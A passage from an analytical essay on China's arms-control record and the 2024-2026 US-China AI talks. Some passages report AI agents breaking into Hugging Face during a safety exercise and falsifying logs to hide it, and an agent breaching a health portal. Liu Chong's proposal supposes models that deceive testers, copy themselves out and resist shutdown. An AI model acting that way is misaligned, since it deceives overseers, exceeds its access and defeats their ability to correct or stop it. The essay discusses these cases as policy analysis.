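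Beijing still says it wants a complete prohibition of nuclear weapons. In the white paper, it says that the countries with the largest arsenals, the United States and Russia, must first make drastic cuts, and that the other nuclear-weapon states should join negotiations "when conditions are ripe". The goal is therefore an equal ban, but states would have unequal duties until then, and the strongest would have to act first. This position is defensible, since the two largest arsenals are several times the size of China's, but it also lets China expand its nuclear forces while calling for their abolition.

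China shows the same preference for looser limits on conventional weapons. The white paper's list of treaties that China has joined includes a protocol restricting the use of landmines, but not the 1997 convention that bans them entirely or the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. The United States is also outside both conventions.

China has proposed a ban in one field where it was behind. In 2008, China and Russia submitted a draft treaty against placing weapons in outer space, where the United States had the stronger military position, and they updated it in 2014. The draft would also forbid attacks on satellites, but it would not forbid states from developing or storing ground-launched missiles that can hit them. China had tested such a missile in January 2007.

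### Autonomous weapons

China made a similar distinction between using a weapon and developing it when governments began to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and kill targets without a person's decision. These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In April 2018 China called for a protocol against the use of fully autonomous weapons, then made clear that the ban would not cover development. States could still have built and stored the weapons legally.

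Four years later, in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), Beijing divided such weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

- It carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No person intervenes at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
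- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China proposes a legal ban only on weapons that meet all five conditions, which are very hard to meet together. For example, the ban wouldn't cover a drone that finds and kills soldiers with no human involvement if an operator could recall it by radio, because it would fail the third condition. It also wouldn't cover a weapon that attacked only a certain type of vehicle, however little control anyone had over it. Hardly any army would want a weapon that met all five conditions, because it would be as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy.

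Gerald Mako, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), calls this a "remarkably narrow line" that leaves out many of the systems Beijing is developing. Some Chinese delegates disagreed, according to researchers who interviewed them and are quoted in a forum post, *China's position on autonomous weapons*. The delegates expected weapons with no human oversight to become possible soon, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. They may sincerely believe this, but it addresses only the second condition, and the definition is narrow because a weapon must meet all five. By comparison, seven European states proposed to outlaw any lethal system that operates completely outside human control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

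China's reasons for caution in the working paper also appear in its AI diplomacy. It warns that general prohibitions could weaken countries' legitimate defences and even their right to use the technology peacefully. It would let countries regulate acceptable weapons "based on their own national situation", and it asks for self-restraint in research and development. It suggests the protocol on blinding lasers as a legal model for banning unacceptable weapons, which would also leave development unrestricted.

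China's votes on autonomous weapons have been as cautious as its drafting. In October 2025, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported negotiating a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature", once states had agreed on definitions and scope. The following month, China abstained when 156 states backed a UN resolution on these weapons. It abstained again in October 2026, when 163 states voted for negotiations and five, including the United States and Russia, voted against. In The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde describes China's position as a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

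China's position on autonomous weapons may have become a little less ambiguous in November 2026, when the convention's parties met in Geneva to decide whether to open negotiations. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* ("The killer robots are already here"), citing The Guardian, lists China among the states that expressed support or readiness for a new protocol. Russia led the opposition, and the United States hesitated to accept a binding treaty. The parties settled for a two-year mandate to develop an agreement, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports, and left open whether it would be legally binding. Because other states have blocked a binding treaty, China hasn't yet had to choose whether to accept one.

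### Unequal duties that China accepts

China has defended unequal rules in climate diplomacy for more than 30 years. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions limits only for developed countries. China ratified it in 2002 without taking on a limit, and within a few years China had become the world's largest emitter. It argued that rich countries had caused most past warming and could better afford to act. The 2015 Paris Agreement blurred the line between developed and developing countries by letting every country set its own target, and in 2025 China promised its first absolute cut in emissions, to 7 to 10 percent below their peak by 2035.

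The 2016 Kigali Amendment requires countries to cut their use of hydrofluorocarbons, cooling gases that also warm the climate, and sets different timetables for different groups of countries. China, the largest producer of these gases, accepted it in 2021.

| | First limit | Final limit |
|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 10 percent cut in 2019 | 85 percent cut by 2036 |
| China and most developing countries | Freeze in 2024 | 80 percent cut by 2045 |
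| India, Pakistan and some others | Freeze in 2028 | 85 percent cut by 2047 |

The classes of countries in this agreement differ mainly in when they must act, and their final obligations are similar. The NPT sets no date by which the obligations of its classes must converge. China accepted real cuts to an industry it dominates, although it gained time to develop substitutes, which its companies could also sell.

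China has even accepted a lower tier temporarily. When it joined the Antarctic Treaty in 1983, it had no vote, because only the 12 founders and later members that did substantial research on the continent could vote. China opened a station there in February 1985 and gained a vote that October. The lower tier was tolerable because the test for leaving it was clear and China could pass it by its own efforts. The NPT offers no comparable way out of its lower tier because its cutoff date is fixed.

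### Export-control clubs and peaceful uses

China's attitude to export-control groups, in which supplier states agree on what they will not sell, has depended a good deal on whether it is a member. It has belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2004, and in 2016 it opposed India's admission on the ground that India had not joined the NPT. China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004, but the members did not admit it. In the white paper, China says it keeps in contact with that regime and two similar groups, and urges them not to interfere with peaceful uses or normal trade.

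Since 2021 China has taken this complaint to the UN General Assembly. It and 26 other states, including Russia, Pakistan, Cuba and Ethiopia, sponsored a resolution on peaceful uses of technology. In the white paper, China describes the resolution as affirming every state's "inalienable right" to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and technology for peaceful purposes, and calling for an end to undue restrictions on developing countries. The wording is close to the promise on nuclear energy in Article IV of the NPT, but it applies to science and technology in general.

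The UN General Assembly adopted *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* on 24 December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. China calls this "broad support" in the white paper, but fewer than half of the 163 states that recorded a position voted in favour. The Assembly adopted further resolutions under the same title in December 2022 and December 2024.

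The resolution doesn't oppose all controls. In a 2022 report, the United Nations quotes it as urging cooperation "without prejudice" to states' non-proliferation obligations, and China has its own export controls. Beijing disputes who should set controls. It considers a restriction legitimate when it comes from a treaty open to all, but suspect when a group of suppliers imposes it on outsiders. China has nonetheless stayed in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts outsiders in this way.

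### How far China has accepted inspection

China's record on inspection also matters, because any limit on AI would require someone to check data centres and perhaps models. That record is best for chemicals. According to the white paper, foreign inspectors had carried out 701 inspections in China under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, more than in any other country. Of these, 508 were at civilian industrial sites, under rules that apply equally to American and German factories.

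China accepts narrower inspections under nuclear agreements. As a nuclear-weapon state, it chooses which civilian facilities to offer for IAEA inspection. In 2002 it also became the first of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to bring into force an Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and access. China's protocol deals mainly with its nuclear cooperation with states that have no nuclear weapons, and does not let inspectors count Chinese warheads. In the white paper, Beijing maintains that each country should decide on nuclear transparency voluntarily, based on its own conditions.

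The nuclear test ban treaty (CTBT) assigns China 11 monitoring stations to host, which detect explosions or sample the air for radioactive particles. The treaty's organisation certified five from December 2016 onwards and a sixth, in Kunming, in August 2025. These stations make a secret test harder, but they work from a distance and don't bring foreign officials into a weapons laboratory.

China also supports a binding protocol to verify the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The United States rejected a draft protocol in 2001, so this is another commitment that Beijing has been able to offer without having to carry it out. The chemical inspections are more persuasive evidence because they are already taking place. They are also the closest match for AI, since most large data centres are civilian and commercial. A data centre that trained models for the Chinese military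 would be closer to the nuclear case, in which China has kept inspectors out.

### Three explanations of the record

Three simple explanations could fit this conduct. China may oppose inequality as such, as its rhetoric suggests. It may object to inequality only when it is placed below others. Or it may use the language of equality to oppose limits on capabilities it still lacks. The table compares each explanation with the main cases.

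| Case | Opposes inequality as such | Opposes a place below others | Opposes limits on what it still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected the partial test ban, 1963 | Fits the treaty's effect, not its equal rules | Fits | Fits |
| Rejected the NPT, 1968 | Fits | Fails, since China would have been in the upper tier | Fails, since the NPT did not limit China's arsenal |
| Joined the NPT, 1992 | Fails | Fits | Fits |
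| Accepted the biological and chemical bans | Fits | Fits | Explains little |
| Signed the CTBT, 1996 | Fits | Strained, since the US kept far more data | Fits if China had tested enough |
| Proposed a ban on weapons in space, 2008 | Fits | Fits | Fails |
| Refused the nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Proposed a narrow ban on autonomous weapons, 2022 | Fails | Explains little | Fits |
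| Accepted easier climate duties | Fails | Fits | Fits, since its industry was still growing |

The first explanation is weakest where equality would have required China to give something up. It can't account for China's membership in the NPT since 1992 or its refusal to join the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons, unless "equality" is so flexible that it excludes very little. The argument that equal treatment should take account of unequal circumstances works for climate change, where China was much poorer than the countries that had to act first, but it doesn't justify letting five states keep nuclear weapons because they tested them before 1967.

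The second explanation best fits China's record with treaties that divide states into classes. China has been comfortable with the NPT, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the climate regime, all of which gave it a privilege or a lighter duty. The main exception is its rejection of the NPT in 1968, which is hard to interpret because of the dispute over who represented China. The Antarctic case suggests that China can also tolerate a lower place if it expects to rise.

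The third explanation accounts for timing better than the second. It fits China's refusal in 1963 to renounce tests it had not yet begun, its willingness to stop testing in 1996, and its care in protecting the development of autonomous weapons. But China has also refused to give up weapons it already has, such as nuclear arms, and has proposed banning space weapons in which it trailed.

None of the three explanations fits the 2017 treaty, which would have put no state above China and prohibited nuclear weapons, which China has had since 1964. A simpler rule fits that case and most of the others. China resists limits on weapons it relies on or is developing, and accepts limits on those it can do without. The same is true of the United States, Russia and France, so this pattern is weak evidence of a specifically Chinese principle. It does suggest that Beijing would judge an AI treaty first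 by what China would have to give up, and that the treaty's form would matter most when the alternatives required similar concessions.

### Why AI may not follow the nuclear pattern

In the white paper, China says it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level its security requires. For decades, a few hundred warheads seemed enough to deter an attack by a country with thousands, so China could accept the CTBT even though it was far behind in test data. Nobody knows whether any level of AI capability would be enough in the same way. If a country's safety depended on how its best models compared with its rival's, stopping in second place would be much more dangerous than it was in 1996.

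Giving up nuclear tests did not slow China's economy, but a limit on AI would also do more harm outside the military, because the same large model can write software, design drugs and help plan an attack. Beijing has defended peaceful uses of nuclear energy and chemistry by separating them from weapons, and that separation is much harder for general-purpose AI.

The precedent is more hopeful for superintelligence than for today's AI. No country has superintelligence, so a ban wouldn't require anyone to give up an existing arsenal. A system that escaped human control would also threaten its owner, and in that respect it resembles the indiscriminate, unstoppable weapon that China says it would prohibit. Beijing accepted the ban on biological weapons, which are also hard to control after release. But China didn't expect those weapons to bring it wealth or a lasting lead, and it might expect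 both from superintelligence until it was convinced the danger was real.

The precedents also come from different governments. Mao's China rejected treaties written while it had no seat at the United Nations, and the China that joined the NPT was poor and diplomatically isolated. Xi Jinping's China can help write the rules and needs foreign approval less. It has accepted the Kigali Amendment and, in 2020, the Arms Trade Treaty, but neither required China to give up a technology on which it expected its future power to depend.

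## What the US-China talks on AI have shown

The US-China talks on AI have dealt mainly with human control of weapons and ways for the two governments to warn each other of accidents. China has not yet had to decide in these talks whether to give up a technology it expects its power to depend on, because neither government has publicly asked the other to do so.

| Meeting | Agreed | Refused or left open |
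|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing concrete | China played down loss of control, and US export controls stayed |
| Lima, November 2024 | People, not AI, decide on the use of nuclear weapons | Other military uses, and any way of checking |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To communicate about AI risks | The form of an emergency channel |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Which incidents count, and any new limits on AI |
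| Shenzhen, November 2026 | By US accounts, human involvement in military decisions and "joint guardrails" | What the guardrails would be |

Officials held these meetings in private. Beijing publishes only brief summaries, so most of the detail comes from Americans, who may blame China for failures and overstate their own successes.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Xi Jinping and President Biden approved talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Los Angeles Times, which spoke to four people who attended, reported that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese delegates dismissed the Americans' worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls.

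Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally views any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He also thought loss of control seemed abstract to Chinese officials. American companies were racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, while China was more interested in using AI across its economy.

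The two governments' summaries of the Geneva meeting support part of this account. Washington said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said it had protested against American restrictions, and it asked for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. China therefore openly acknowledges raising export controls, but the claim that its delegates dismissed the danger of losing control of AI comes only from people who spoke to an American newspaper. Six months earlier, China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement by 28 countries and the EU that mentions problems of control, so its delegates may have doubted American motives more than the danger itself.

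Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is uninterested in AGI and thinks it trails because it lacks the means to lead. He told the same newspaper that the heads of leading Chinese laboratories openly complain of having too little computing power, and that some say they may never catch up. According to the article, Beijing also has a habit of stressing how far behind it is to win easier terms, as it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. In an AI treaty, China could similarly ask for looser limits for itself than for the United States, much as it did on climate.

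The first agreement came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The wording would allow either country to use AI to detect incoming missiles or advise commanders, provided a person made the final decision, so it is narrower than the Los Angeles Times's description of it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. The United States had already adopted this rule in 2022, and neither country is known to have wanted a machine to make the decision. Both countries therefore gave up little by agreeing, and the agreement included no way to check that they complied.

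### Beijing, May 2026

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but that it seemed uninterested. Its attitude changed in the spring of 2026, after the American company Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. The Los Angeles Times reports that the model alarmed officials in both capitals, and that before Trump's visit to Beijing in May they quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel. A senior American official said the two governments should set one up but had not yet decided what form it would take.

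The Beijing summit seems to have produced little more than a willingness to talk. Ng lists better communication on AI risks among the combined results of the May and September summits. Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026) reports that in July a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, mentioned an "important consensus" on AI between the two leaders and said China was willing to put it into practice. He did not explain what the consensus was. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said before the summit that almost no US policymakers supported formal talks on governing AI, because they saw AI as a race that only one country could win.

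### Washington, September 2026

Ten days before Xi arrived in Washington, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI called on companies to slow their most advanced AI work. Amodei also argued that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports the response of the Chinese foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun, who criticised fear-mongering and "vicious competition" and called for AI's "open and inclusive development". He may have been answering Amodei's point about China more than the call to slow down, but he did not welcome the prospect of a slowdown by China's strongest competitors.

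Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the emergency channel with Chinese officials at trade talks the weekend before the summit. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes this as the two countries' first AI dialogue, but they had held one in Geneva two years earlier. China's commerce ministry more precisely called it the first under their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The setting may suit Beijing, since officials already bargaining over tariffs can more easily link AI safety to chip access.

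On the first full day of the summit, Trump ruled out new limits on AI. He wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), which quotes Bloomberg. Beijing did not describe its position that way, although Guo's remarks ten days earlier were broadly compatible with Trump's description.

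Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed on two practical measures, a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) describes the same measures, based on the White House's account. The governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs.

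The two governments differed on what to call the technology. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, and named the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Xinhua used "AI" throughout its report. In November, Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the Shenzhen meeting used *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, when reporting Xi's remarks, and *chaoji zhineng*, superintelligence, when reporting Trump's. Beijing was apparently willing to translate Trump's term but not to adopt it.

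The difference could cause confusion in a treaty. Washington uses the term for AI in general, so the dialogue's American name doesn't show that the two governments have discussed superintelligence in the strict sense, let alone whether to ban it.

They also have yet to define an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, that one likely trigger was an AI agent, a program that acts on its own over many steps, breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. In July 2026, for example, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal.

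Triolo thinks each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on when to notify each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel would handle attacks less well, because a government that had launched one would have no reason to report it truthfully.

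### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange their best methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping the technology under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the incident channel was not yet working in mid-November. The governments were still relying largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters' sources cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

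Relations over chips worsened in the same week. On 15 November the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains and promised to work together against theft and smuggling. The next day Washington tightened its rules on Chinese access to chips in foreign data centres. The Chinese foreign ministry objected to "exclusive groupings". Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks* quotes Guo as accusing the United States on 17 November of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Beijing was still making its Geneva complaint but was now also willing to discuss safety.

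When Xi met Trump on 19 November, he asked for closer communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives this as his whole position on AI at the meeting. He had made the same demand in his Shanghai speech in July. Xi was now asking an American president to discuss the danger that his delegates had reportedly dismissed as theoretical in 2024.

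It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Neither Xinhua's report of the summit nor Bessent's account to CNBC the next day, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions one. Any results it had on testing or incidents are therefore not public.

Bessent reported an agreement on military AI but described it in two ways. He first said the leaders had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in any military decision by AI, then that no *major* military operation should start without a human. The first version would cover a small drone choosing whom to shoot, while the second might cover only the order to begin a war or a large attack. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Xi's call for human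 control fits both versions but doesn't confirm either, so the agreement is known only from Bessent's account.

Trump's claim to have agreed on guardrails has equally little support. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he announced at the White House on 20 November that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details and no date for negotiations. HuffPost Greece, crediting Reuters, reports that he told NBC that he and Xi both thought guardrails were good to have, at least on a minimal basis. When NBC asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not gone into definitions. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention an agreement on guardrails. Still, Trump's position had shifted somewhat since September, when he wanted no guardrails.

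He did not extend this to international rules. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" or anything that would control or stifle the technology. The care he called for in Shenzhen was national or bilateral. A tiered treaty and an equal ban would both be global regulation in his sense, since they would bind American companies to rules that other countries had helped write. For now, Washington's position is as large an obstacle to either design as anything Beijing has said.

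### What the two governments will accept

Both governments accept narrow measures against dangers they share. Neither wants a computer to start a nuclear war or an escaped program to look like an attack by the other side. The measures they have agreed on are also easy to accept because they do not require any company to train a smaller model or delay a release. Exchanging methods for testing models would go a little further, but it would not restrict what either government could release.

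No public record shows either government offering to limit its own development of AI. Xi has asked for human control without naming anything China would stop doing to preserve it. In the interview where he announced the military agreement, Bessent said American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Officials may have discussed stricter limits in private, but nothing either side has published depends on them.

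Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, suspects that September's modest results may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. In VOA's report of a panel discussion, he says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so the United States fears losing its lead and China sees no reason to settle for second place. He still thinks talks can help each side understand the risks and build some confidence.

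In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the Chinese economist Cui Fan says Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while the United States keeps its technological advantage. The same article rejects three-way nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia as neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than theirs. If Beijing applied that reasoning to computing power, where China is also far behind, it would refuse any limit that preserved the current ratio between the two countries.

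The talks also differ in form from the equal decision-making among all states that China recommends to the world. Trump speaks of the two countries as the only leading players in AI, and Xi describes their relationship as one between "two major countries" based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". This equality is between two great powers and leaves out smaller countries. Beijing can reasonably say that a line for reporting accidents needs only the two countries most likely to cause them. If the two began to write rules for everyone else, China would have trouble reconciling that with its principle. The talks have not reached that point, so they show only that Beijing will discuss AI outside the UN, not that it would accept a privileged place in a treaty.

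### Liu Chong's graded responses

One proposal from China would go further than the official talks. Liu Chong is a scholar at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank that outside analysts widely link to China's Ministry of State Security. He proposes that the two countries agree on common terms for AI's risks, on responses that grow stronger as the danger increases, and on when developers should slow or halt training. He argues against a single, permanent red line for AI.

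Under such a scheme, American and Chinese developers would respond to the same test findings in the same way. Suppose, for example, that tests found a model could help an unskilled person attack a power grid. The agreed response might be stronger security and more testing before release. If a later model deceived its testers about what it could do, the developer might have to slow training until it understood why. If a model copied itself to outside computers and resisted attempts to shut it down, the developer would have to halt training.

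The scheme grades dangers rather than states, so it is not a tiered treaty. Neither China nor the United States would have to enter a lower class, and no country would gain a permanent right to build what others may not. In that respect, the scheme resembles Beijing's 2023 proposal to sort AI systems by risk. It is not an equal ban either, because a developer could resume training once it had dealt with the danger, and might eventually build a system that a ban on superintelligence would forbid regardless of its test results.

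A scheme that responds to dangerous behaviour has clear attractions for Beijing. It would apply first to whoever had the most capable models, currently American companies, whereas a fixed compute threshold could favour the United States. It would also avoid permanently committing China to a limit whose effects nobody can foresee. Washington might see the same features as a way to slow the United States while China catches up.

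Shared terminology would be useful even without the rest. The two governments do not yet agree on what to call AI, and they have not said publicly what counts as an incident. An agreement to halt training "when control is at risk" would mean little if American officials took the phrase to mean a model that evades its testers, while Chinese officials took it to mean a model that has already escaped.

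The hardest part would be deciding when a danger had reached the next grade. The developer would usually have the best evidence and the strongest reason to play down the danger, and its government might share that reason. A government that halted a training run would want proof that its rival was not secretly continuing its own. The agreement would therefore need common tests, some access for each country to the other's laboratories, and perhaps an outside body to settle disputes, none of which the official talks have produced.

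It is unclear how much official support Liu has. Because CICIR has links to the state, officials probably know of the idea and can tolerate its publication, but Chinese scholars can publish proposals that their government never adopts. In its published accounts of the talks, Beijing does not report proposing graded halts to training.

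## Whether Beijing would read a tiered treaty as containment

Unlike Liu Chong's scheme, a tiered treaty would sort countries, and the main objection to it is that Beijing would take it for containment, a policy of keeping a rival from growing stronger. The argument has four steps:

1. A tiered treaty would rank states.
2. It would rank China below the United States, or freeze China in second place.
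3. Beijing already regards American limits on technology as containment, so it would regard the treaty the same way.
4. Beijing would refuse a treaty that it regarded as containment.

Any of these steps could be wrong. A treaty that names two classes of member ranks them, but one that sets the same test for every country does so only if some can't pass. China might share the upper tier with the United States, in which case no country would legally rank above it. Beijing might also see limits that China helped write differently from limits that Washington imposes. And governments sometimes sign treaties they resent, because they get enough in return or because the alternative is worse.

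### Why Beijing would be suspicious

Influential Americans openly say they want to keep China behind. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a podcast from 2026, Chris McGuire says American policy should permanently aim for the largest possible lead over China. His host, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, recalls the head of a major AI laboratory telling him a few years ago that the export controls only had to slow China for three or four years, and then the race would be over. Many people in the laboratories expected AI to be improving itself by then, which would make the leader impossible to catch. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, which the company fears would use powerful AI for repression.

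A Chinese official who had read these statements could reasonably ask whether any proposed limit served the same purpose. But the statements are about export controls and the race, which Washington conducts without asking Beijing. Beijing's complaint about limits imposed from outside would apply to a finished American draft offered for signature, but not to a treaty that Chinese diplomats had negotiated. Beijing's anger about chips is therefore not enough to support the third step, and the best place to look for more evidence is in what Chinese specialists have written about the NPT as a model for AI.

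### Chinese scholars on an AI version of the NPT

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, who both teach at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reject the nuclear model outright in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy"), a 2025 article in a peer-reviewed Chinese journal of international politics. They argue that a central authority can monitor nuclear weapons because the weapons need scarce materials and large plants, whereas AI spreads through open publication and has uses in countless fields. In their view, a nuclear inspector knows what the danger is and has to find out where it is, but nobody knows in advance what danger AI will pose or where it will appear. Su and Jia call this condition "common ignorance".

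Their political objection applies more directly to a tiered treaty. They see the NPT as the work of two superpowers, and they say that using it as a model readily reminds people how it restricted latecomers. A country that expected a similar regime for AI would have a reason to rush its development before the cutoff. China's own history supports their point, since it tested its first bomb little more than two years before the NPT's cutoff date. They also describe the Biden administration's January 2025 framework for AI exports, which the Trump administration dropped, as an attempt to draw a "technology blockade circle" around America's main competitors.

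Other Chinese specialists are more open to binding rules, though they prefer other models. In March 2026 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published essays on the misuse of AI by non-state groups. In one, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University recommends learning from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. He wants a convention that sets minimum standards for safety reviews of open-source models and for the transparency of algorithms, with regular assessments and a fund to help countries comply. The protocol's Kigali Amendment gives China a later timetable than rich countries but a similar final limit. Lu's model therefore allows different treatment without giving any country a permanent privilege.

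Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua centre goes further in the same collection. He wants multilateral export controls to cover highly capable models and key equipment, and he wants cloud companies to check who is training large models on their computers. He cites the American framework that Su and Jia call a blockade as a partial example. He concedes that such rules mostly serve to win the technology race, but thinks they also keep powerful models away from unidentified users. His acceptance seems to depend on many countries adopting the controls together.

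The nuclear model has American critics too. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. American critics mostly ask whether such a treaty would work, whereas Su and Jia also ask whom it would hold back. A few scholars can't speak for the government, even when they work at institutions close to it. Still, their publications suggest that many Chinese readers would see a copy of the NPT as containment, but might not see a binding treaty with a different structure that way.

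### Would Beijing refuse, or sign and cheat?

McGuire thinks Beijing would see any limit on its AI as arms control, which it deeply distrusts. He reports that leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. In their view, Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He also thinks China has not had an experience like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which changed minds in Washington and Moscow by bringing the superpowers close to nuclear war. Within nine months, they had agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban.

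McGuire's White House experience gives his account some weight. He says in the podcast that Biden administration officials considered and rejected managing AI jointly with China, partly because they didn't expect Beijing to cooperate in good faith. They also thought a joint regime would be much riskier than a large American lead.

McGuire's evidence about Beijing is weaker. He doesn't name the strategists, so readers can't check how widely the army shares their view, and Party writers use the word "struggle" for almost any contest. He gives no example to support his claim that China has a poor record of keeping arms-control promises. His claim that China never faced a nuclear crisis is also not quite true. In 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border, and Chinese leaders left Beijing because they feared a Soviet nuclear attack. But they did not turn to arms control afterwards,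 so he may still be right about the lesson they drew.

China's treaty record supports him only in part. His account fits direct negotiations with the United States over limits, such as the nuclear talks that Beijing refuses to join, but it poorly fits treaties that most of the world has joined, such as the chemical weapons ban.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) claim almost the opposite in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They say China has a "strong preference" for AI arms control because it intends to cheat. In their view, American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They add that a general slowdown would give China, which is behind, time to catch up.

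The second of these reasons is sound as far as it goes, because any runner-up gains when the leader slows down. The charge of planned cheating rests on analogies. Dodge and Hochberg cite China's conduct under trade agreements, Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War and Soviet violations during the Cold War. None of these cases is an arms-control treaty that China signed. They also mention a hacking campaign in which, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude Code tool against about thirty targets and got into roughly four. That is good evidence of Chinese espionage, but great powers that keep their treaties also spy. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude largely wrote their section on the current state of AI, which includes the interpretation of WAICO as a means of slowing the leader.)

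Beijing's diplomacy fits McGuire's view better. A government that wanted a treaty in order to break it would presumably propose limits on training and press Washington to sign. China has proposed no such limits. It asks for dialogue and chips, and calls in general terms for human control of AI, as a government would if it wanted access to technology and distrusted caps.

The two accounts disagree about Beijing, but both call for tighter export controls. Dodge and Hochberg want these controls instead of a treaty, whereas McGuire hopes they will eventually lead to one. He argues that if the controls widened the American lead enough, Beijing would come to fear American AI and welcome even modest limits on it. China would also be more likely to comply, because it would fear that superior American models could detect cheating. If he is right, the fourth step of the containment argument fails,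 because a China that felt contained would sign anyway.

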